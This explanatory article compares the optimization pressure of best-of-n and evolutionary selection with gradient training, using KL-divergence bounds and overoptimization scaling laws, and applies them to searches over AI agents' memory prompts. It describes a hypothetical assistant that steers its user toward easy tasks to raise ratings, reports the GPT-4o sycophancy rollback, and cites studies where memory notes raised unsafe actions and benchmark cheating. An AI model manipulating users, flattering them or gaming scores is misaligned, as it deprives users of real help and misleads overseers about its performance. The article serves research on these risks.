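# How much optimization pressure do best-of-n and evolutionary selection exert compared with gradient training?

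## What is being compared, and why does memory raise the question?

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure pushes a system toward high values of some score. People who build systems out of language models mainly apply it either by generating many candidates and keeping those that score best, or by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to raise the score. Selection is measured in candidates, while training is measured in steps and data, so it is not obvious how to tell which pushes harder. The answer matters because pushing hard toward an imperfect score tends to raise it in ways nobody wanted.

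The comparison has a fairly new practical use in designing memory for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, and developers can use selection alone to search over the instructions that govern those notes, without changing the model's weights. If selection exerts little optimization pressure, these searches will find little beyond better note-taking, but if it exerts a lot, they might also find notes that change what users ask for.

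### From a base policy to a higher score

A language model may give different answers to the same question because it assigns probabilities to possible answers and then draws one. The base policy is this probability distribution before the optimization in question begins. "Base" is a relative term. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured all change relative to GPT-3 models that had already been trained on human demonstrations. A score is a number that an evaluator assigns to an output. The evaluator may be a person, a suite of tests or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

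Best-of-n is the simplest way to raise the score. It draws n independent answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, so every new question requires another n draws. When the candidates are prompts or programs, a developer runs the search once and reuses the winner.

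Evolutionary search repeats selection in rounds, varying a starting design, scoring the variants, keeping the better ones and varying those in turn. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 account of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, describes a modern form in which a language model rewrites computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and some of the better-scoring programs go back to the language model as material for the next round. The proposer is whatever generates the new candidates. It can be random noise, blind mutation or, as in AlphaEvolve, a language model that makes informed changes. Because later candidates descend from earlier winners, the search can reach designs that a single round of sampling from the starting point would almost never produce.

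Gradient training changes the weights directly. A gradient lists, for every weight, how much a tiny change in that weight would change the quantity the developer wants to raise or lower. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves this quantity, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. In supervised training, the developer supplies the desired output, and each step makes that output more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, an evaluator scores them, and the update makes each output more or less probable according to its score. The developer doesn't need to know how the evaluator works, because the gradient is computed from the model's own probabilities.

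Gao and colleagues, who tested both methods, write that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy produced by the previous step. Evolutionary search falls between the two. It accumulates changes as reinforcement learning does, but its only information about each candidate is the score and whatever else the proposer gets to read.

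### When the score and the goal come apart

Heart surgery offers a familiar case of an imperfect score. In 1989 New York became the first American state to require public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass operations fell by 41% over the next three years, from 4.17% to 2.45%. But in a survey, 66% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published outcomes for the bypass patients but not for those with torn aortas.

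The published death rate is a proxy score, the number that people act to improve. The public wanted patients to do well, including the sickest, and a measure of that would be the gold score. A surgeon can lower the published rate by operating better or by choosing easier patients. Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the reward for choosing easier patients, and because the 41% fall is risk-adjusted, it probably reflects some real improvement. But Leivaditis and colleagues point out that no adjustment model fully accounts for how ill patients are, so some reward for avoiding hard cases remains.

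The terms "proxy" and "gold" come from work on reward models. Gao and colleagues needed a gold score that was easy to compute, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels as proxies. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked both scores. Both rose at first, but with more optimization the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is known as overoptimization.

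Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert stresses that an overoptimized model does improve at the proxy, even on examples it was not trained on. Testing on fresh data, the usual precaution, can therefore miss the problem. Lambert's example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model endorse nearly anything a user said. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the update. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days.

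### Loops inside loops

Many optimization procedures have an inner loop, in which a single system learns or acts, and an outer loop, which compares whole systems and selects which ones to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied one such procedure, population-based training, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Several models train in parallel by gradient descent. After each interval, the procedure overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate, and resumes training.

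The two loops can reward different behavior even when they use the same score. Suppose the inner loop responds only to the result of the current step, while the outer loop selects systems by their score at the end of the interval. The inner loop then penalizes a habit that slightly lowers the current score but makes later steps easier, while the outer loop may preserve it. This can happen without any component planning ahead, as long as systems with the habit finish with higher scores than systems without it.

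### Agents that keep notes

Memory is now an ordinary feature of AI products. ChatGPT introduced it in early 2024, and Gemini, Claude and Copilot have since added their own versions (Hindustan Times, *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*). The mechanism can be as simple as the one in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, a directory of files that the model can read, create, edit and delete, and that persists between conversations. Anthropic's software automatically adds a short instruction telling the model to check the directory before doing anything else, to record its progress as it works, and to assume that it may lose anything it has not written down.

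A memory prompt is an instruction that tells an agent what to store, revise and retrieve between sessions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats such prompts as a memory policy written in natural language, which an agent can follow without a change to its weights. A memory program does the same job in code. One prompt might tell an agent to save every fact a user mentions, another to keep only corrections, and another to write a plan for the next session. These choices affect how well the agent performs, and it is hard to predict which will work best.

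So developers try them out. A crude search would run an agent with each of 200 memory prompts through the same series of multi-session tasks, average each prompt's scores and keep the prompt with the highest average. This is best-of-n with n = 200, except that the candidates are prompts instead of answers. The agent's work across sessions is the inner loop, and the comparison of prompts is the outer loop. If a language model then writes variations on the top prompts, the search becomes evolutionary.

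Versions of this already exist. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which an assistant talks with simulated users whose circumstances change. A language model rewrote the assistant's memory prompt each cycle using feedback on the assistant's performance. The memory score rose from 0.172 to 0.197, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the assistant's performance when given the user's current details. The gain was modest, but the rewritten prompts turned vague instructions into specific rules. In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026) evolved entire memory programs. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial memory layer as "optimized against internal benchmarks" for agents that improve across sessions.

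What such a search can discover depends on the benchmark. In older tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the agent receives a finished conversation and then answers questions about it, so nothing it writes can alter what the user said. In *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent acts, receives feedback, updates its memory and acts again on a later task that depends on the earlier ones. In one set of tasks, the agent shops over six sessions, and an early purchase determines which later ones will fit. Agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo do poorly on MemoryArena, which is a good reason for developers to want interactive tests. Interaction also lets an agent's behavior affect its later scores in more ways.

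### Two kinds of useful note

An assistant might help a small business owner with her accounts and receive a rating after every session. It notes that her bank puts the day before the month in dates, and that last month's totals didn't match because two invoices appeared twice. These notes serve memory's intended purpose by helping the assistant get the next month's accounts right on the first attempt, and its rating goes up.

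Suppose instead that the memory prompt tells the assistant to record which kinds of session earn good ratings and to "build on strengths". The assistant notes that she rates spreadsheet formatting highly and account-matching poorly. It starts sessions by offering to tidy a spreadsheet, and occasionally says that matching accounts is really a job for specialist software. After some weeks, she mostly brings it formatting work. The ratings rise here too, but the assistant is no better at anything, and she has lost help with the task she most needed done.

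The second assistant is doing cross-session steering, which means writing to memory or acting now so that later inputs, users or tasks change in ways that raise later scores. Nobody asked it to do this, and each note might be true. Krueger and colleagues describe the same structure in a recommendation system that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better by predicting clicks better, or by changing its audience until the people who remain are easy to predict.

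Some influence on later inputs is welcome, so forbidding all of it would rule out useful behavior. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alert for drivers, which prevents crashes and so changes the data it makes predictions about. An accounts assistant that reminds its user to bring all her invoices also makes its own later work easier, and she would presumably welcome the reminder. Whether the influence is good depends on whether it serves the designer's purpose, but a performance score specifies only the result to achieve, not how to achieve it.

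A score can completely hide the difference. Suppose users bring 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so it completes 70 out of 100.

| Memory prompt | Easy requests | Hard requests | Success on easy | Success on hard | Total completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60 | 40 | 90% | 40% | 70 |
| Better notes | 60 | 40 | 90% | 65% | 80 |
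| Steering notes | 80 | 20 | 90% | 40% | 80 |

A search that ranks prompts by their total scores has no basis for preferring better notes to steering notes. If the steering prompt shifts one more request from hard to easy, the search ranks it higher. More test runs would only make the totals more precise. To tell the two prompts apart, a developer has to decide beforehand to record something besides the score, such as the mix of requests.

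Replaying fixed conversations would remove the opportunity to steer, but it would also make the test less realistic. When Cheng and colleagues tested memory systems on conversations that another model had produced, the system that had ranked first in live interaction dropped to fourth. Their live environment is itself partly scripted, unlike conversations with actual customers. Each session's opening message and the final questions are fixed in advance, and only the conversation in between responds to the assistant.

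There is good evidence that notes can greatly change agents' later behavior without anyone intending it. In experiments from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores, and the agents wrote notes to that effect. In later high-stakes simulated tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from almost never taking an unsafe action to taking one in 66% to 81% of episodes. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated tests raised another model's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, although a third model barely changed.

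These agents were applying old lessons too broadly. They were not steering anyone, and no search had selected their notes for a high score. The results do show that a few lines of memory can strongly change an agent's behavior. They also suggest that reading the notes would be an unreliable safeguard, since Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how much unsafe behavior followed.

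A search can select a memory strategy that gets people to ask for easier things only if the proposer generates one. The base rate of steering is the probability that a fresh proposal contains a working strategy of this kind. If the rate is one in a hundred, a search over 200 prompts would very likely encounter one. If it is one in a billion, plain sampling would have almost no chance, but an evolutionary search might assemble the strategy from parts that each help a little, and a language model that reads past transcripts might identify which sessions score well and propose the strategy much sooner. The strategy would then still have to outscore prompts that simply take better notes. How many candidates would a search need, and from what kind of proposer, before it found and kept such a strategy?

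## How many bits does picking the best of n candidates supply?

Picking the best of 1,024 candidates counts as 10 bits of selection, because it takes ten halvings to reduce 1,024 candidates to one. This measures effort, and it doesn't apply to gradient training, which has no candidates to count. A scale that covers both methods has to measure the result, by how unlikely such a good outcome was before any optimization.

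### Measuring a result by its improbability

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a scale in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An outcome's score is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends the scale to outcomes that are not equally likely by using a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability without the optimizer. A score of 2 bits then means there was a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well anyway.

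The main objection to the measure is that someone has to choose the default. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* (2023) quotes a criticism based on one of Yudkowsky's own examples, in which a friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The natural default is a driver who turns at random at every intersection, which the visitor never expected. To construct that default, he has to forget that his friend is competent while keeping the rest of his beliefs, and there is no general method for doing that. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* adds that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A sensible default has to reflect this difference, so whoever specifies it must already have largely judged how hard the task is.

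The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3, and another is a coin flip between 0 and 4, worth 2 on average. The guaranteed outcome scores 0.58 bits and the coin flip 0.79, so the worse action gets the higher score. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) makes the related point that a ranking alone can't determine whether an even chance of the best and third-best outcomes is preferable to a near-certainty of the second-best, so any comparison of uncertain results needs numerical values.

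The measure is hard to repair. *Optimisation Measures* lists six reasonable conditions, including that the measure should rise whenever the average value of the outcome rises, and proves that only a rescaled version of that average satisfies all six. The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping one condition and measuring the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well on average. He quantified the change using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

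The problem of the default is less serious for language models, because the base policy is an actual distribution that anyone with the model can sample from. But it returns when comparing two searches with different proposers. Ten bits of selection among random edits to a memory prompt will probably achieve much less than ten bits among a capable model's suggestions, because the suggestions come from a better distribution. The other objection still applies in full, so the gain in score must be calculated separately from the number of bits.

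### What selection does to each candidate's probability

Give each possible candidate a quantile F, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than it does. A candidate with F = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of fresh draws. Suppose that scores are continuous, so that ties never occur. A particular candidate wins if it is among the n draws and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. It has n chances to be among the draws, and each of the others scores lower with probability F. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the candidate's probability density by

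n · F^(n−1)

With n = 100, this factor is 37 for a candidate at the 99th percentile and close to 100 for one at the top. It falls to 1 at about the 95.5th percentile, and candidates below that point are less likely to appear than under the base policy. For a median candidate, the factor is about 10^−28.

Because F is never more than 1, the factor is never more than n. This n-fold bound means that ten selection bits can double an outcome's probability at most ten times. It holds even when the scores aren't continuous or sensible, because best-of-n can only output something it has drawn. If a single draw has some property with probability p, at least one of n draws has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. A trait that appears in one output in a million will therefore appear in at most one in a thousand after best-of-1,000, even if outputs with that trait always score highest.

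### From the ratio to KL divergence

The n-fold bound limits how much more likely any one outcome can become. KL divergence measures an average change across outputs. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the original policy, averaged over the outputs the optimized policy produces. OpenAI uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization a procedure has done.

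For best-of-n, the logarithm of the ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln F, so the only missing quantity is the average of ln F for the winner. The winner's quantile is below some value u only if all n draws are below u, which has probability u^n. It follows that F^n is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a uniform variable averages −1, so ln F averages −1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

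| Candidates (n) | Selection bits | KL in nats | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

For large n, the KL divergence is about one nat less than ln n, because the output that best-of-n selects isn't always in the top 1/n. With n = 100, it falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time.

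Yudkowsky's measure gives a slightly higher figure than either column. For continuous scores, the best of n draws averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats, or 10.8 bits for n = 1,000. Part of the difference arises because only the worst possible outcome scores zero, so a single draw with no selection already averages 1.44 bits.

The measures agree exactly for a different rule, which draws candidates until one reaches a fixed score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this rule. If a share w of the base policy's outputs reaches the threshold, the rule needs 1/w draws on average and makes every passing output 1/w times as probable. Its KL divergence from the base policy is therefore exactly ln(1/w), which is Yudkowsky's measure for an outcome right at the threshold.

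With a threshold that one output in ten meets, this rule beats a fresh draw from the base policy 95% of the time, at a KL of 2.3 nats. Best-of-10 uses the same number of draws on average and wins 91% of the time, at 1.4 nats. If the threshold is loosened until its KL is also 1.4 nats, its win rate drops to about 88%. Both methods are plain sampling, but the threshold rule has the higher win rate for a given average number of draws, while best-of-n has the higher win rate for a given KL from the base policy.

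The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of about 10 nats before the true objective started to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same KL. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization. The two methods may still produce different results at the same KL.

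### The formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, and that the true value can be far lower. Researchers had treated the formula as exact for several years.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. With ten draws, the good output is nearly certain and the true KL is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. With 60,000 draws, the formula gives 10 nats, but the true KL is barely higher because ten draws were already almost certain to include the good output. The true KL cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, because the good output's probability starts at one half and can at most double.

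If the winning output has base probability ε, the formula is accurate while nε is much smaller than 1. Once nε is much larger than 1, the error grows roughly as ln(nε). Beirami and colleagues also tested the formula on prompts with Google's Gemma 9B model. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives much the same answer every time, the formula was already far off at about 20 draws.

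Another example from the paper is closer to the problem of finding a rare strategy. A model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, selection almost always picks the best of the four common outputs, and the true KL is about 1.4 nats, compared with 3.6 from the formula. The KL stays near 1.4 nats until n reaches around 10,000, when the rare output becomes likely to appear, and then climbs toward 9.2 nats. If a developer stopped at 100 candidates, the search would appear to have converged, and they couldn't tell from the scores that a better output existed.

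Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a different proof that makes it clearer how KL is lost. The proof starts with n draws from an exponential distribution, the largest of which has a KL divergence of exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n from a single draw. A non-decreasing function can turn these draws into scores with any distribution, so the largest draw becomes the highest score. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The KL stays the same if the function keeps distinct draws distinct, but it can shrink if the function gives some of them the same score.

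Ties in the score have this effect, and they probably matter more for memory searches than repeated outputs do. Two memory prompts of several hundred words are almost never identical, but they can easily get the same score. Suppose a benchmark has 20 pass-or-fail tasks and one prompt in ten passes them all. Best-of-n can't distinguish between those prompts, so if it breaks ties at random, it makes each of them at most ten times as probable. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, whether the search tries 100 prompts or 100,000.

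### The same selection on other scales

Mroueh's method also works for other measures of the distance between distributions, which give very different figures for the same selection. For the best of 100 candidates with continuous scores, the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.945 out of a possible 1. The chi-squared divergence is about 49. The KL divergence is 3.6 nats, but it rises to 94 nats if the two distributions swap places in the formula, so that the average runs over the base policy's outputs.

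The last two numbers differ so much because they weight outputs differently. The usual KL averages over best-of-n's outputs, which are mostly high-scoring ones whose probability rose by a factor of less than 100. The reversed KL averages over the base policy's outputs, most of which best-of-n has made extremely rare. The first number is therefore more relevant to concerns about new behavior appearing, and the second to concerns about old behavior vanishing. For the appearance of a rare strategy, the most relevant measure on Mroueh's list is the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter that gives more weight to large increases in probability. As that parameter goes to infinity, his bound becomes ln n, which is the n-fold bound in logarithmic form.

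Selection can also be softer than always keeping the winner. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a version that draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. One parameter adjusts the procedure from an ordinary base-policy draw to best-of-n. If that parameter stays fixed as n grows, the pressure levels off. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that with finitely many candidates, this procedure is always closer to the base policy than it would be with infinitely many. Adding candidates to a soft selection rule may therefore add little pressure, so the candidate count alone can overstate how much pressure the search has applied.

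### How much score the bits buy

If candidates' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average score of the best of n candidates is roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the overall average. This approximation is too high for small n.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain the square root in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For any policy at a KL divergence of K from the base policy, and any positive number t, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases, so the bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since best-of-n has a KL divergence below ln n, its gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln n). The exact KL formula gives a tighter limit.

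| Candidates | Average gain, normal scores | Limit from √(2·KL) | √(2 ln n) | Average gain, exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 | 4.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 4.29 | 8.79 |

Gains are measured in standard deviations, so if memory prompts average 60 points on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 10 would score about 68, the best of 100 about 73 and the best of 10,000 about 79. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles the selection bits and takes a hundred times as many evaluations, but raises the gain by only about half.

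The limit of σ√(2K) applies to every optimization method, including reinforcement learning, as long as the upper tail of the base policy's scores (how often very high scores occur) is no heavier than a normal distribution's. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm can't beat the limit, because it depends only on this tail. The last column of the table shows the gains for exponential scores, which have a heavier tail. With the same standard deviation and the same number of bits, the best of 10,000 gains more than twice as much as it does with normal scores.

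This is a reason to be cautious about applying the normal figures to memory searches. They are probably reasonable if prompts differ in many small ways that add up. But if a few prompts do something qualitatively different, such as changing which requests users make, their scores might be far higher than the spread of the other prompts would predict.

Some of the gain may also be luck. Suppose the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and testing adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 100 prompts would then appear to beat the average by about 18 points. On a fresh set of tests its advantage would be about 9, because chance accounted for half the variance in the original scores. Picking one prompt out of 100 still counts as 6.6 bits of selection.

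Aouad and colleagues found a similar limit when the score comes from limited data. In their model, M comparisons between pairs of answers determine the proxy score, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. The gain in true reward is at most the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). If pM is 1,000, the second bound becomes the smaller one when K passes about 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches with roughly 5,400 candidates. Selecting harder than that can't raise the limit on true reward, and it might reduce the reward itself. They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They conclude that optimizing against a reward model is much like using noisy evidence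 to pick the best of several independent normal draws.

### Selecting every answer, or selecting once

All these figures describe a single act of selection, and the total is very different when a system selects again for every answer.

Suppose a company has to answer 1,000 unrelated questions. If it draws 64 answers to each and keeps the best, it makes 1,000 selections of 6 bits each. Each answer is at most 3.17 nats from the base policy, but KL divergences add up across independent choices, so the whole set of answers can be about 3,170 nats away. If the company instead tests 64 memory prompts, keeps the best and uses it for every question, it makes only one selection, which supplies 6 bits in total no matter how many questions it answers.

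The limit holds however much testing goes into the choice. The company might run every prompt through 10,000 sessions and collect gigabytes of scores, but if the proposer never sees them, they only determine which of the 64 prompts wins. Naming one of 64 takes 6 bits. The limit doesn't grow with prompt length either. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) applies the KL bound to whole sequences, so for a memory prompt of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), picking the best of 1,000 comes to at most 0.003 nats per token. Selection on that scale can't tune a prompt word by word, so nearly all of the winner's content comes from the proposer.

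Selecting once can have a large effect, though a much weaker one than selecting every answer. Suppose each of an agent's answers has an independent 50% chance of containing a compliment. The chance that 1,000 answers all contain one is 1 in 2^1000. If the score rewards compliments, picking the best of 64 candidates for every answer would make this practically certain. Picking once from 64 candidates could make it at most 64 times as likely, which is still effectively impossible.

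But answers that share a memory prompt aren't independent. If one proposed prompt in 50 tells the agent to compliment everyone, a randomly chosen prompt has about a 1-in-50 chance of producing 1,000 compliments in a row. A search over 64 prompts has a 73% chance of including at least one such prompt, and will keep it if compliments raise the score enough. Six bits of selection are enough because the prompt governs every later answer. Cross-session steering works the same way, since one instruction about what to record can affect every later session.

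Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction using Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers optimized it once, but the machine had to search for good moves again in every game. Counting the programmers' choices wouldn't show how well it played. Similarly, log2 n limits what the outer loop contributes by choosing among agents, but not how much optimization the chosen agent performs while it works, and a capable agent can do a great deal with a short instruction.

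Some arrangements fall between the two cases. A service that tests eight memory prompts separately for each of 1,000 customers supplies 3 bits per customer, or 3,000 in total, and each customer's agent can change in a different way. Each round of an evolutionary search selects from a distribution that earlier rounds have changed, so the limit of log2 n bits applies to each round, not to the whole search.

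In a single round, the n-fold bound limits the chance of selecting a rare strategy. Choosing one of 200 independently proposed memory prompts supplies 7.6 bits. If one proposal in 10,000 contains a working steering strategy, the chance that the winner contains one is at most 2%, however much steering would raise the score.

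## Does best-of-n overoptimize faster or slower than reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n overoptimizes faster than reinforcement learning per nat of KL divergence. Its gold score rises sooner and also starts falling sooner. At equal proxy scores, the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning goes on to reach a higher gold score. Most of the direct evidence comes from the experiment by Gao and colleagues, and later work mostly builds on the two formulas they fitted to its results.

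### The founding experiment

The gold score in this experiment came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and kept a tenth for testing. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining pairs.

They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large changes in any single update. They rescaled the results so that the unoptimized model averages zero and the gold score has a standard deviation of one.

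One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and scored well on both. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

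Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect answers that score well under the gold model but don't satisfy people, because the gold score is itself the output of a model.

### Two curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the curve is

R = d(α − βd)

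and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so they can be optimized further before the gold score falls.

The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But they chose and fitted the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the fitted curve predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes, although the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

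Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at βd when d = e^(α/β − 1). After the peak, the gold score falls back to the starting policy's score when KL reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

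Suppose β is 0.1 for both methods, and α is 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.3 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they reproduce the pattern Gao and colleagues observed.

| KL in nats | Candidates needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.63 (peak) | 0.52 |
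| 10 | 60,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 54.6 | about 10^24 | −1.77 | 0.74 (peak) |

Best-of-n reaches a gold score of 0.6 at a KL of 4 nats, while reinforcement learning reaches it at about 11. Best-of-n is also well past its peak at a KL where reinforcement learning is still improving. Measured by KL, best-of-n therefore both optimizes and overoptimizes faster.

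Best-of-n overoptimizes at a lower KL, but the second column shows why this matters less in practice than it seems to. Going from 1,400 candidates to 60,000 lowers best-of-n's gold score by only 0.04 in this example, and the score would fall steeply only with millions of candidates per question. Reinforcement learning can reach a KL of 50 nats just by training for longer, so a developer is probably more likely to overoptimize badly by accident with it. With a very poor proxy, best-of-n could still do real damage at a practical n.

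### Why the gold score falls at all

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. If the proxy score is a normally distributed gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the selection favors noise, but the expected gold score still rises in proportion to the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute part of α to this loss, and the β term mainly to a change in the relation between proxy and gold at extreme scores. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

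For questions with right and wrong answers, accuracy at large n depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores, according to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). Suppose half of all answers are right, and that scores average 1 for right answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 is then right two times out of three, but an answer that scores 4 is right only one time in seven. Best-of-n therefore improves accuracy when n is small but greatly reduces it when n is large, even though the proxy gives right answers a higher score on average.

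The true reward can also improve steadily, which is one of four patterns that the same paper derives from the shapes of the two distributions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If a developer's independent measure of quality peaks and then falls, the developer therefore has some reason not to expect a second rise.

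Overoptimization also occurs in gradient methods that have no separate proxy. Direct alignment methods train a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. When the constraint on KL was loose, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

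Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, but Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, has a similar error. The two formulas are probably convenient summaries of similar hump-shaped curves, so the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is weak evidence that gradient training overoptimizes in a fundamentally different way.

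### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, where each step builds on the last, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This growth rate does not explain why so much of the KL does not raise the score.

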